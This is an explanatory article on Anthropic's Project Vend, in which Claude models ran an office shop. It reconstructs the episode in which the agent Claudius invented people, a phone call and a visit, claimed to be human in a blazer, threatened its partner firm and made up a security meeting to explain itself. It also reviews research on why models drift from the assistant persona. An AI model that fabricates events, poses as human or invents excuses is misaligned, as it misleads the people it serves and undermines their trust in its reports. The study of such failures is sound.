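# Identity and coherence lapses in Anthropic's Project Vend across Claude versions

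## What is Project Vend, and what changed between its versions?

Project Vend is an experiment in which a language model runs a small office shop for months at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conducts it with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses. The agent, Claudius, was running the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office by the end of March 2025, and a newer version was still operating in 2026.

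Anthropic divides the project into two phases, which it described in June and December 2025. Phase two had newer Claude models, more tools and a supervisor agent. In phase one, Claudius lost money, gave customers false information and, for about a day, claimed to be human. The business did better in phase two, but the companies had changed both the model and much of the set-up around it, so the improvement could have come from either change.

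### How a language model runs a shop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or change a price by itself. Engineers turn it into an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps, by writing an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. At each step, the program sends the model the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), its recent history and any new messages. The model replies with a message for someone or a request to use a tool. The program carries out any request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Engineers call everything around the model its scaffolding or harness, or more plainly its tooling. This includes the instructions, tools, stored notes, required procedures and any other agents.

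In phase one, a request for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, started this cycle. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its report on that phase, Claudius searched the web and quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. Stocking such a product takes many more rounds: an email to a wholesaler, a reply, a price entered in the checkout system, and a message back to the customer.

Running the shop does not change the model's parameters, so Claudius can use information about last week's orders only if it is in the text that the program supplies today. The context window limits how long that text can be. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put that model's default limit at 200,000 tokens, with up to a million in a test version. A token is a word or part of a word, so 200,000 tokens are roughly 150,000 English words. Months of customer messages, search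 results and emails add up to more than that.

Some of the text then has to be dropped. Andon Labs had already faced this problem in Vending-Bench, its February 2025 simulation of a vending business, which used a sliding window that dropped the oldest text as new text came in. The firm's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described this in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* (2026). They had built the first real shop in about three days, using almost the same code with the simulated parts replaced, so Claudius probably lost its oldest history in the same way, although neither founder said so outright.

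Claudius could make up for lost exchanges by saving short notes, such as the shop's current balances and projected cash flow, and rereading them later. This works only if the agent writes the right thing down and later looks it up. A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent may read it back as fact. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described false notes made by Vendo, a related Andon Labs agent that took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases that had never happened. Lichtenberg does not name the model behind Vendo, so the case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about Claude.

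### The phase-one shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged Claudius on Slack and could pay with Venmo. Claudius decided what to stock and set the prices in the checkout system. It also had tools for web search, email and taking notes. It relied on Andon Labs staff for physical work such as restocking.

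Andon Labs also served as the wholesaler, but nobody made this apparent to Claudius. Anthropic reports that the email tool could not send real mail. Willison writes in his blog post *Project Vend* that people reviewed the emails before they reached the outside world, but Anthropic's own description is the better authority. Anthropic also told Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was on Slack. Some of Claudius's mistakes about its situation therefore came from its operators.

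Anthropic published an excerpt of the system prompt, with placeholders for the names, addresses and sums. It begins "You are the owner of a vending machine" and sets the task of making profits by selling popular products bought from wholesalers. The owner has a name, an email address, a starting balance and a "home office" that is also the main storeroom. If the balance falls below zero, the owner goes bankrupt. Each slot in the machine holds about 10 products, and the inventory holds about 30 of each product. The owner is also told to be concise with others.

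One line of the prompt describes the owner as "a digital agent" that can pay "the kind humans at Andon Labs" an hourly fee to restock or inspect the machine, and can ask them questions for free. The prompt thus assigns a persona, the character that a language model presents in a conversation. This character is a shop owner with an office and an address, but the prompt also identifies Claudius as an AI that needs people to do physical work.

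Andon Labs wanted the character to act like an entrepreneur. Petersson told Latent Space that it was supposed to consider stocking an item once several people had asked for it. Backlund had expected it to study sales data and try out snacks. Instead, it behaved like an assistant and looked for whatever anyone requested. Odd special orders on Slack, such as tungsten cubes, became the centre of the experiment.

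### Identity claims, fabrications and coherence lapses

Claudius's errors in phase one differ in kind, and they need not share a cause.

An identity claim is a statement by the agent that it is human, has a body or has acted in person. Claudius made one when it told customers it would deliver products "in person".

A fabrication is an event, person, account or fact that the agent reports but that never existed. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had invented.

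A coherence lapse is a statement or action that contradicts the agent's records, its instructions or facts that others have given it. For example, an employee questioned why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius eventually announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A single sentence can make an identity claim, describe an event that never took place and contradict the system prompt, as when Claudius wrote that it had attended a contract signing in person. Poor commercial judgement is separate from these lapses. When Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it lost the shop an easy profit but didn't contradict anything in its records.

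None of the terms implies an intention to deceive. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the firm's vending machines at several companies, says that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. Andon Labs judged most of the false statements unintentional. An agent may give a customer the wrong order status because the correct information no longer fits in its context window, or because it did not use a tool to check.

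### What changed in phase two

By June 2025 Andon Labs had already given Claudius better tools. The fuller account of the changes is Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), subtitled *Phase two* and dated 18 December. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not train a special shopkeeping model or add new defences against manipulation. It did rewrite the instructions, and it supplied:

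- customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders;
- an inventory system that always shows what Claudius paid for each item;
- a web browser for checking prices and delivery terms;
- tools for feedback forms, reminders and payment links, so that Claudius could collect money before ordering.

The instructions also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Two more agents joined Claudius: Seymour Cash, its supervisor and nominal CEO, and Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. Wall Street Journal reporters tried the phase-one and phase-two set-ups in their newsroom.

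The second version also changed how the agent handled simultaneous conversations, though customers could not see the difference. In phase one, a single agent dealt with every conversation in turn. Backlund told Latent Space that with ten Slack threads open, it had to jump between unrelated orders and research tasks as messages arrived. The second version split the agent into parallel branches, each with a context specialised for its own thread. The branches "share a bit of memory", so a customer still seems to be talking to one Claudius. The contents of that memory are not public. This design keeps unrelated orders out of each branch's context, but a promise made in one thread may also be missing from the others unless the shared memory includes it.

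Dating the changes takes some inference because Anthropic marked several of them on a chart of the shop's performance but gave no dates in its text. It also cautions that the phases are not cleanly separated, since work on the set-up never stopped. The supervisor probably arrived around the middle of 2025. One of Seymour Cash's messages sets a "Q3" revenue target, which suggests July to September. Andon Labs, writing on 28 August, mentions a deployment where a CEO and two operations agents had worked together "for months", and its excerpts of a CEO agent come from Claude Sonnet 4. That fits Anthropic's shop, but Andon Labs does not name the office. The trading name in its excerpts, Vendings and Stuff, does not identify the shop either, because both Claudius's business and an agent running on an OpenAI model used it.

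Backlund didn't give a version number for the model used in 2026, saying only that "we're running the latest Sonnet model" in the episode that Latent Space released on 4 June. It was probably Sonnet 4.6, the newest Sonnet at the end of May, which came out on 17 February according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, an entry in that research group's database of models. The tools had also changed. In phase two, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to take part in every purchase. By the time of the interview, the agents could buy from Amazon through computer use, which means operating a website much as a person does.

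| Model | Known dates | Tools and procedures | Agents | Locations and customers | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (phase one) | About a month, including 31 March and 1 April 2025 | Web search, simulated email, notes, Slack, price control | Claudius | One fridge in San Francisco; Anthropic staff | Start and end dates; full system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (phase two) | Probably in use by August 2025 | Phase-two tools, added step by step | Claudius; Seymour Cash, probably from mid-2025 | San Francisco; Anthropic staff | Date of the switch from 3.7; which tools came before Sonnet 4.5; start of the parallel branches |
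| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (phase two) | In use by 18 December 2025 | CRM, purchase costs on display, browser, forms, payment links, reminders, required price and delivery checks | Claudius, Seymour Cash, Clothius | Two machines in San Francisco, others in New York and London; Anthropic staff | Date of the switch from Sonnet 4; opening dates |
| Later Sonnet, probably 4.6 | In use by 4 June 2026 | Purchases through computer use | Claudius for daily requests, Seymour Cash for new projects | Anthropic offices and staff | Version number; date of the switch; full list of tools |

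Customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic noticed that after many months, its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals and tried less often to trip it up. A later version could therefore look steadier partly because customers were putting less pressure on it.

### What the public record contains

Nearly everything known about Claudius comes from the two companies that run it, Anthropic and Andon Labs. Anthropic has published two reports, and Andon Labs has published a safety report that draws on seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users. The safety report's excerpts are anonymised and shortened. Several of its most striking fabrications come from OpenAI models, so only the passages labelled Claude are relevant to Claudius. Andon Labs' founders have also given long interviews, including The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* and one with Latent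 Space. Journalists have published some accounts as well.

On questions of set-up, documents from the time deserve more trust than later recollections. Petersson told Latent Space that the first shop ran on Sonnet 3.5, and Backlund did not correct him. But Anthropic named Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its report of 27 June 2025, as did Willison in his post about the report. Petersson may have been thinking of Vending-Bench, since the same interview covers a well-known breakdown of Sonnet 3.5 in that simulation.

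Praise for the later versions needs similar care. Petersson said of the office machine in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better", but Lichtenberg gives no sales or error figures with the remark. The article also presents the original idea as a business with "no human input", but Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of trouble with customers.

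Neither company has published full logs, and Andon Labs does not read all of them itself. Andon Labs says its staff follow the Slack messages while other language models scan short, overlapping stretches of the agents' output for misbehaviour. Those models see so little context that they often cannot tell whether a statement is true. A reasoning model occasionally checks longer stretches. "We're also probably missing some things", Backlund said in 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often each version lapsed. The record is more reliable for large public episodes than for small ones, because Anthropic's employees would be unlikely to miss an agent that spent a day on Slack claiming to be human but could easily miss a single false sentence in one customer's thread.

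## What happened when Claudius said it was a person in a blazer?

Between the afternoon of 31 March and some time on 1 April 2025, Claudius invented a colleague, quarrelled with the company that restocked its shop and told customers that it would meet them in a blazer and tie. This claim to be human made the episode famous, but Claudius had already invented other things before making it. Claudius went back to normal after recording in its notes a meeting that never took place.

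Anthropic's June 2025 report gives the only dated sequence of events. It refers to an afternoon, a night and a morning, but gives no clock times. Later accounts by Andon Labs' founders and a magazine journalist include more of the messages, and most of what they add fits that sequence.

### The quarrel with Andon Labs

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. The subject was so ordinary that the story could easily have gone unnoticed if Andon Labs had employed a Sarah.

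A real Andon Labs employee pointed out the mistake. Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". It was now defending a fabrication to someone who knew it was false. The threat was impractical, since a break with Andon Labs would have left nobody to restock the fridge.

Claudius also complained about Backlund's replies that night. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been answering its formal business letters with very short Slack messages. Claudius objected to this unprofessional style, declared the business agreement over and said it would find another company for physical tasks. Its operators had told it that it was using email, where short replies that are normal on Slack can look rude. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*,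 the complaint is about slow replies, and Claudius tells Backlund that "it's time for me to move on and find other suppliers".

*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's article for The New Yorker, describes a phone call that Claudius invented and quotes several of the messages. Claudius complained to Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping it, and said it had called the firm's main office to complain. Anthropic's list of its tools includes nothing that would have let it make a phone call. Backlund replied, "it seems that you have hallucinated the phone call if im honest with you", and pointed out that the firm had no main office.

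Claudius answered that it clearly remembered going to Andon Labs' headquarters "in person", at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic quotes the same claim and gives the purpose of the supposed visit as "our initial contract signing".

Claudius's claim to have visited an office is the first identity claim in any account of the episode, because visiting an office takes a body, while software with the right tool can place a phone call. The claim also directly answered Backlund's objection, since a company with headquarters must have an office. If Lewis-Kraus gives the exchange in the order it happened, Claudius had already invented at least two events, the talk with Sarah and the phone call, and people had corrected it on both.

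Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he had seen the agent make up stories and then look for ways out of them at other times. It once mentioned a friend it had met at a conference on international snacks. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, it replied that they had only chatted briefly and that it would not feel comfortable asking. Claudius played down the friendship to avoid being caught out, whereas in the quarrel with Andon Labs it added to its story.

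### The promise to customers

Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the human character from the conversation with Backlund "trickled into" the chats Claudius was having with customers at the same time. Claudius began telling Anthropic employees who asked about their orders that it was a real person.

According to Anthropic, on the morning of 1 April Claudius told customers it would deliver products "in person" while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Petersson remembers it giving a time of 11:30 a.m., the only clock time in any of the accounts.

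Anthropic also published a screenshot of one message. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes it as a Slack message in which Claudius tells someone called Connor that it is at the vending machine and describes its location and clothes. When people pointed out that nobody was there, Claudius said that it had been there and they had missed it, according to the video in Learning Library. Claudius stood by these statements even though customers could see the place for themselves. Its earlier promise to deliver something could have been a mistake about who would carry it.

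Employees told Claudius that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry goods. Petersson says it became defensive, insisted that it was a real person and grew "kind of like adversarial". The identity claim was also a coherence lapse, because it contradicted the system prompt, which called Claudius "a digital agent". That line was probably in the model's context each time it claimed to be a person.

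After first defending itself, Claudius "became alarmed by the identity confusion", Anthropic writes, and tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It had only simulated email, so it could not have reached them. Anthropic has not published the messages, so it is unclear whether Claudius was reporting a fault in itself, an impostor or the employees who doubted it.

### How it ended

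Claudius used April Fool's Day to explain its behavior. Anthropic writes that it "eventually realized" what day it was, which suggests it worked this out alone, but two other accounts credit people with the idea. In the video, someone points the date out to Claudius. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that one person had become very uncomfortable and asked whether it was all an April Fool's joke. Some employees suspected Andon Labs of staging it, which Petersson denies. Claudius probably took its explanation from a question like that person's rather than from checking its own records.

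Claudius then invented a meeting with Anthropic's security team, which it had been trying to email. According to Anthropic, Claudius claimed the team had told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Anthropic says no part of the episode was a joke. Petersson describes Claudius's notes on the meeting as a transcript of a long discussion with top security staff, which concluded that Claudius had been compromised and should apologise to everyone it had offended.

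Claudius posted apologies to its customers, gave the story to baffled employees and stopped claiming to be a person. Petersson said the agent "snapped back" to its usual persona and behaved as if the earlier events had not happened.

Claudius was right that it was not human, but the reason it gave was as much a fabrication as the conversation with Sarah. The invented meeting let it blame unnamed pranksters and drop the human character. No account records Claudius acknowledging that it had made false statements.

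The episode also left a false record in the notes, which Claudius could later have read as fact. Neither company says whether anyone removed the entry. Anthropic could not establish what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table lists events in Anthropic's order as far as possible and labels each by type. Anthropic's account omits the phone call, so the table places it where Lewis-Kraus does.

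| Event | Kind | Anthropic | Founders on The Cognitive Revolution | Lewis-Kraus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with Sarah | Fabrication | Afternoon of 31 March; opens the episode | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Threat to replace Andon Labs | Defence of a fabrication, or a complaint about service | After the correction about Sarah | After Backlund's short messages | After customers complain about unfulfilled orders |
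| Phone call to the main office | Fabrication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | After the threat |
| Visit to 742 Evergreen Terrace | Fabrication and identity claim | Overnight | During the quarrel with Backlund | After Backlund's correction |
| Delivery in person | Identity claim | Morning of 1 April; blue blazer, red tie | 11:30 a.m.; blue shirt, red tie | Not mentioned |
| Emails to Anthropic security | Alarm | After employees question the claim | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
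| Meeting with security | False explanation | After Claudius realises the date | After someone asks about an April Fool's joke | Not mentioned |

The accounts disagree mainly about how the quarrel began. Anthropic starts with Sarah, while Lewis-Kraus starts with customers complaining about orders that had not arrived. When he retold the story in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he included an invented Andon Labs employee, presumably Sarah. But he placed the threat before that invention, and Anthropic places it afterwards. He also said the shipping delays behind the complaints were mostly Claudius's fault.

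Both accounts of how the episode began could be true. Late orders would have given Claudius a reason to discuss restocking, the subject of its imaginary talk with Sarah. Claudius may also have made its threat more than once. Anthropic quotes it as "alternative options for restocking services" and Lewis-Kraus as a plan to "consider alternate service providers", which look like two different messages. Backlund said that Claudius had tried to get Andon Labs fired "a couple of times".

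Anthropic's report is the most trustworthy source for the order of events because the company had access to Claudius's notes, published its account within three months and gave dates. Lewis-Kraus is the better source for the wording of the phone-call exchange, since he appears to quote Backlund's message as typed, down to the missing apostrophe. His article doesn't date the exchange, which can be placed on the night of 31 March only because it leads to the same Simpsons address that Anthropic reports from that night. Lewis-Kraus's radio version is weaker evidence because he was summarising aloud. Anthropic's Logan Graham also retold the story on the television programme 60 Minutes, but gave no date.

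The founders were there, but they were speaking from memory months later. Petersson's "blue shirt" is a small slip, since the message in the screenshot mentions a navy blazer. More importantly, he told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius had behaved this way for "more than, like, 36 hours". Anthropic says the trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March. Even if it began at noon, 36 hours would run until midnight at the end of 1 April. Either it began earlier, or Claudius recovered very late, or Petersson overestimated, so "about a day" is a safer description.

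Some retellings attribute the identity crisis to the shop's finances. Museum of Failure's *Anthropic Project Vend* says the crisis came as profits plummeted and that Claudius controlled a real bank account. Anthropic does not connect the episode with the shop's finances, and Backlund described the account as an entry in Andon Labs' own database. People often confuse the episode with one in the Vending-Bench simulation, where the founders told Latent Space that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down over money and reported a daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime.

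### What the episode cost

In its report, Anthropic links no purchase or loss to the episode. The report's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder, so it includes both days of the episode. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to Claudius buying many metal cubes and selling them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports a fall of 17 per cent on a single day in April, also because of underpriced tungsten cubes, and mentions it after describing Claudius's return to normal. He does not give the date, but neither he nor Anthropic links the fall to Claudius's claim to be human. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic again lists the identity crisis separately from the shop's losses.

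The threats came to nothing, and Andon Labs went on stocking the shop. But the episode took up people's time and tried their patience. Staff had to correct Claudius repeatedly, at least one person was upset enough to ask whether it was a joke, and Claudius told customers to expect a delivery from someone who did not exist. None of the accounts records whether their orders arrived late as a result. The damage was small partly because Claudius could do little without human help.

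Anthropic thinks that similar behaviour could distress the customers and coworkers of an agent doing a real job. It was also struck by how quickly Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs. It compared this with its researchers' findings about models that were too righteous and over-eager, in ways that could put legitimate businesses at risk. It adds that if many companies used agents built on similar models, the agents might all fail for similar reasons.

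Anthropic warns against drawing too much from a single case. It "would not claim based on this one example" that the economy will fill up with agents having "Blade Runner-esque identity crises", a reference to the film about artificial humans. It concludes only that models can behave unpredictably when they work through very long histories. That caution is justified, because one episode in about a month of trading cannot show how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done this in other shops, or whether it would have done it again in this one. Neither company has published the messages that came just before Claudius first mentioned Sarah, so outsiders cannot tell whether something a customer wrote helped to start the episode.

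## What could make a language model claim to be human?

Anthropic wrote of the blazer episode in its report on phase one, "We do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion." Anderson Cooper of 60 Minutes later asked Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, how Claudius could come to think it wore a blazer and a tie. Graham answered, "we just genuinely don't know", according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

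Several causes are plausible, and more than one may have contributed. An explanation has to account for the timing of the claims as well as their content. Claudius had traded for at least two weeks with no reported claim to have a body, made such claims for about a day and then stopped. A condition that held all month could have made the claims possible, but it would not explain why they came on 31 March. Chance may also have played a part, since language models usually choose each word partly at random and can respond to the same situation with either a true or a false sentence.

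### The role in the prompt

The system prompt gave Claudius a name, an email address and a home office, all of which suggest a person, and called it a digital agent in only one line.

Giving a model a professional role changes what it tells people about itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) one of four professional roles or a neutral prompt. Each model answered four questions about where its knowledge came from and how far it could be trusted. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers with a neutral prompt, 34.3 per cent in the role of a small business owner, and 24 per cent in the role of a neurosurgeon. Some models in the neurosurgeon role described going through medical school and a surgical residency.

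Diep's prompts gave the models human careers, such as 25 years as a surgeon, whereas the published part of Claudius's prompt contains no life story. Claudius also promised to turn up in a red tie, which goes much further than giving an answer that leaves out being an AI.

Claudius's prompt mentioned in passing that it was a "digital agent", but the published part included no instruction for answering a customer who asked about this. Diep's second experiment suggests why the mention may not have been enough to prevent such a promise. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent, while "Always prioritize honesty", which does not refer to questions about the model's nature, raised it only to 26.2 per cent.

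Diep did not test Claude. Among the 16 models tested, average disclosure rates across the professional roles ranged from 2.8 per cent to 74.2 per cent, and a model's size was a weak predictor of its rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have fallen anywhere in that range.

Outsiders also lack the full prompt. Evan Ratliff, a journalist who staffed a start-up with AI agents, said in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that without the prompt, nobody can tell how much of such an experiment is "sort of a stage play", because small changes in wording can make a model behave differently. Anthropic's report gives this concern a little support, since it mentions telling Claudius that it need not stick to ordinary office snacks, and that instruction is not in the published excerpt.

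Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the prompt on 31 March. The role probably made it easy for Claude to act like a human shop owner, but Claude had the same role on all the days when it didn't claim to be human.

### Operators who misled the agent

Anthropic had told Claudius that Slack was email and had not made clear that Claudius's wholesaler was Andon Labs. Anthropic says Claudius discovered some of the "somewhat deceptive" aspects of the set-up but does not say when.

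This explanation fits the quarrel over Backlund's curt replies best, since an agent that has caught its partners in a falsehood has some reason to distrust them. It fits the earlier, ordinary conversation with Sarah poorly. It also doesn't explain the blazer, because finding out that its email is really Slack gives an agent no reason to think it has a body.

A misleading set-up could have contributed less directly, by filling the context window with inconsistent facts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a model given inconsistent context to an actor with inconsistent stage directions, who may try to give a believable performance and fail. Its example is a model that contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Claudius had to be both an owner with an office and a digital agent without one, and had to write formal letters to people who answered in chat. Inventing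 a visit to headquarters is one way, though a poor one, to reconcile such details.

### A crowded context window

Claudius's instructions were a few hundred words long, in a context that could hold well over a hundred thousand. As messages accumulate, the instructions become a smaller share of the text, and a model may give them less weight even though the program still supplies them at every step.

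Backlund of Andon Labs told Latent Space that almost the main lesson of the firm's first simulation was that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of". He added that AI companies were not yet really training their models for long contexts.

The timing is harder to explain by a full context window. The simulation used a sliding window, and its makers confirmed to Latent Space that the amount of text in it stayed constant. If the shop worked the same way, its window filled up at some point and stayed full for the rest of the month. If a full window were enough to cause trouble, there should have been trouble on many days. A full window also doesn't explain the recovery, because no account mentions anyone clearing Claudius's history on 1 April, and Backlund recalled that the first version was hard to restart.

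The content of the context window may have mattered more than how full it was. By the night of 31 March, the recent text included a dispute in which Claudius had repeatedly defended false statements. Each new reply had to follow on from those statements, so Claudius's insistence that a phone call to the main office had taken place set a precedent for claiming a visit.

### False notes that come back as facts

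An agent can also save something it made up in its notes and later read it back as fact. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that assume their stored memories are accurate and never check them. Zhang and Li call the result memory contamination. The following example is only an illustration, because no published account shows that Claudius saved a note about Sarah.

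1. A customer asks when the sparkling water will be back. Claudius replies that it has discussed this with Sarah at Andon Labs, who promised a delivery on Tuesday. There was no such discussion.
2. Claudius saves a note: "Sarah (Andon Labs) confirmed water for Tuesday."
3. The exchange with the customer drops out of the context window. The note survives, with nothing to show where it came from.
4. Another customer asks about water. Claudius looks up the note, promises Tuesday and saves a second note recording the promise. Two notes now agree with each other.
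5. A real employee says that nobody called Sarah works there. Claudius has one message against two records of its own, and it may side with the records and invent a further detail to explain the conflict.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a remedy for the second step. Before the agent saves a fact, a language model scores five times, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports it. The agent saves the fact only if the average reaches 0.7. In tests where half of the candidate facts were false, the check cut the false share of stored facts to 34.1 per cent in one set of real conversations and 36.7 per cent in another. In the first set, the agent also threw away 42 per cent of the true facts. The check would catch an invented Sarah if the model compared the note with Andon Labs' actual messages, but it could easily pass the same note if the source text were Claudius's own reply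 to the customer.

Something similar happened to a Google model playing the video game Pokémon. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, describes "context poisoning", in which false information gets into the agent's saved goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. In another case, the agent spent many hours looking for a special tea to give a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in a later remake of the game, so this error came from the model's training, not its notes. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built the set-up, had a second copy of the model check for hallucinations every 25 turns, but that copy caused some fixations itself. Prompting the model to play as a complete newcomer worked better and prevented several such mistakes.

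Ratliff gave Kyle, an AI agent at his start-up, little more than the role of founder and asked about its background. Kyle answered that it had been to Stanford and had worked at two earlier companies. This answer was saved in a memory document that Kyle consulted before every conversation, so the biography came back each time and became fixed. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that Kyle generally knows it is an AI, which is also in the document, but occasionally denies it. He now runs his agents mostly on recent Claude models, but he switches models often and does not say which one produced the biography or the denials, so this is weak evidence about any particular Claude model.

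Claudius's notes explain the end of the episode better than its beginning. If Claudius reread its note about the invented security meeting, that false note would have kept it identifying as an AI from then on. Only the unpublished logs could show whether a false note had also contributed to its human persona the night before.

### Drifting out of the assistant's character

The causes so far don't explain why the invented character was a businessman in a blazer. To explain that, we need to look at how companies make language models.

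In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it by and about people. To continue a novel or a forum argument, it has to work out what each character would say next, so it learns to imitate many characters. Post-training then adjusts the model so that it normally answers as one of them, a helpful AI assistant, but it can still imitate the others.

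Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use this account to explain the blazer claim. They argue that when the model plays the assistant, it draws on characters from pre-training, many of whom are human, and that this sometimes results in an assistant that behaves like a literal human. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short version of their essay, also cites the blazer claim. The full essay includes other cases. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later ran Anthropic's shop, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar.

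This theory would explain the clothes and the contract signing, which one would expect of a businessman in a story. But it explains the episode only loosely. Marks and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 4 playing the villainous AI of science fiction, with a secret goal of making paperclips, after they had started its answer with a line about a secret goal. If a model can draw on both human and machine characters, the theory needs something more to predict which will appear, and Claudius's prompt suggested both. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

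More direct evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who measured characters inside three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The team averaged these for each role and for the model's normal behaviour, and then subtracted one from the other:

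Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the other roles

The result is a direction in the space of the model's activations. The further the activations lie along it, the more assistant-like the model is at that moment. Researchers can push the model towards the assistant or away from it by adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction, which they call steering.

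To see what happens to a model's identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the job while still calling themselves language models. Pushed away from the assistant, all three more often became someone else:

- Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human. As a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over ten years' experience, and as an economist it said it was born in São Paulo.
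- Llama left the assistant's character most often, and its new characters were split evenly between human and nonhuman.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred nonhuman characters.

A model that leaves the assistant's character may therefore claim to be human, and how likely this is depends on the model. Lu and colleagues did not measure Claude. They used it only to help run the study, for instance to draw up the list of roles and play some of the users.

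Steering is artificial, so the team also looked for drift in ordinary conversation. Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the three models close to the assistant persona. Emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it, especially when the user demanded that the model reflect on its own workings. Most shop business resembles the requests that kept the models steady. The exceptions are Backlund telling Claudius that it had hallucinated a phone call and, the next day, employees telling it that it could not wear clothes. Drift fits how the episode escalated but does not explain the conversation with Sarah, which Claudius invented before anyone had challenged it.

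In the drift experiment, the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what it has just read, although each message also reflects the conversation so far. A character that depends so heavily on the last message can disappear quickly, which may help explain Claudius's recovery. Claudius went back to normal after it realised that it was April Fool's Day, which, Anthropic writes, seemed to offer it a way out. But the experiment's conversations lasted only 15 turns, while Claudius had been trading for weeks, and models may behave differently over longer histories.

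Petersson has suggested almost the opposite tendency. After seeing Claudius and its supervisor talk all night, he told Latent Space that models are helpful assistants "deep down" and go back to that when they talk for long enough. On 31 March, Claudius was moving away from its assistant-like self, though it did eventually return to it.

### Was it an identity crisis at all?

A simpler reading is that Claudius wrote what a shop owner would write. In the version Graham told CBS News, an employee asked about an order, and Claudius replied that the employee could come down to the eighth floor and would recognise it by its blazer and tie. People often describe their clothes when they arrange to meet a stranger. Such a reply is a likely continuation of a prompt about a shop owner and a customer waiting for goods, and a model can produce it without having beliefs about itself.

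Ratliff's agents regularly did this on a smaller scale. When asked about their weekend, they said they had been hiking, usually near San Francisco, because the question implied they were people with weekends. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that they made up about 10 per cent of what they told him. On this view, Claudius was no more in crisis than an agent that invents a hike, and its claims attracted attention because customers could check them by walking over to the fridge.

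The alarm that followed needs no deeper explanation either. In most stories, a man whose colleagues insist that he has no body would be alarmed and might well call security. Anthropic titled its account of the episode "Identity crisis", but wrote that Claudius seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". The second description is safer, because "crisis" implies that Claudius had a settled sense of itself and lost it, and the published messages are not enough to establish that.

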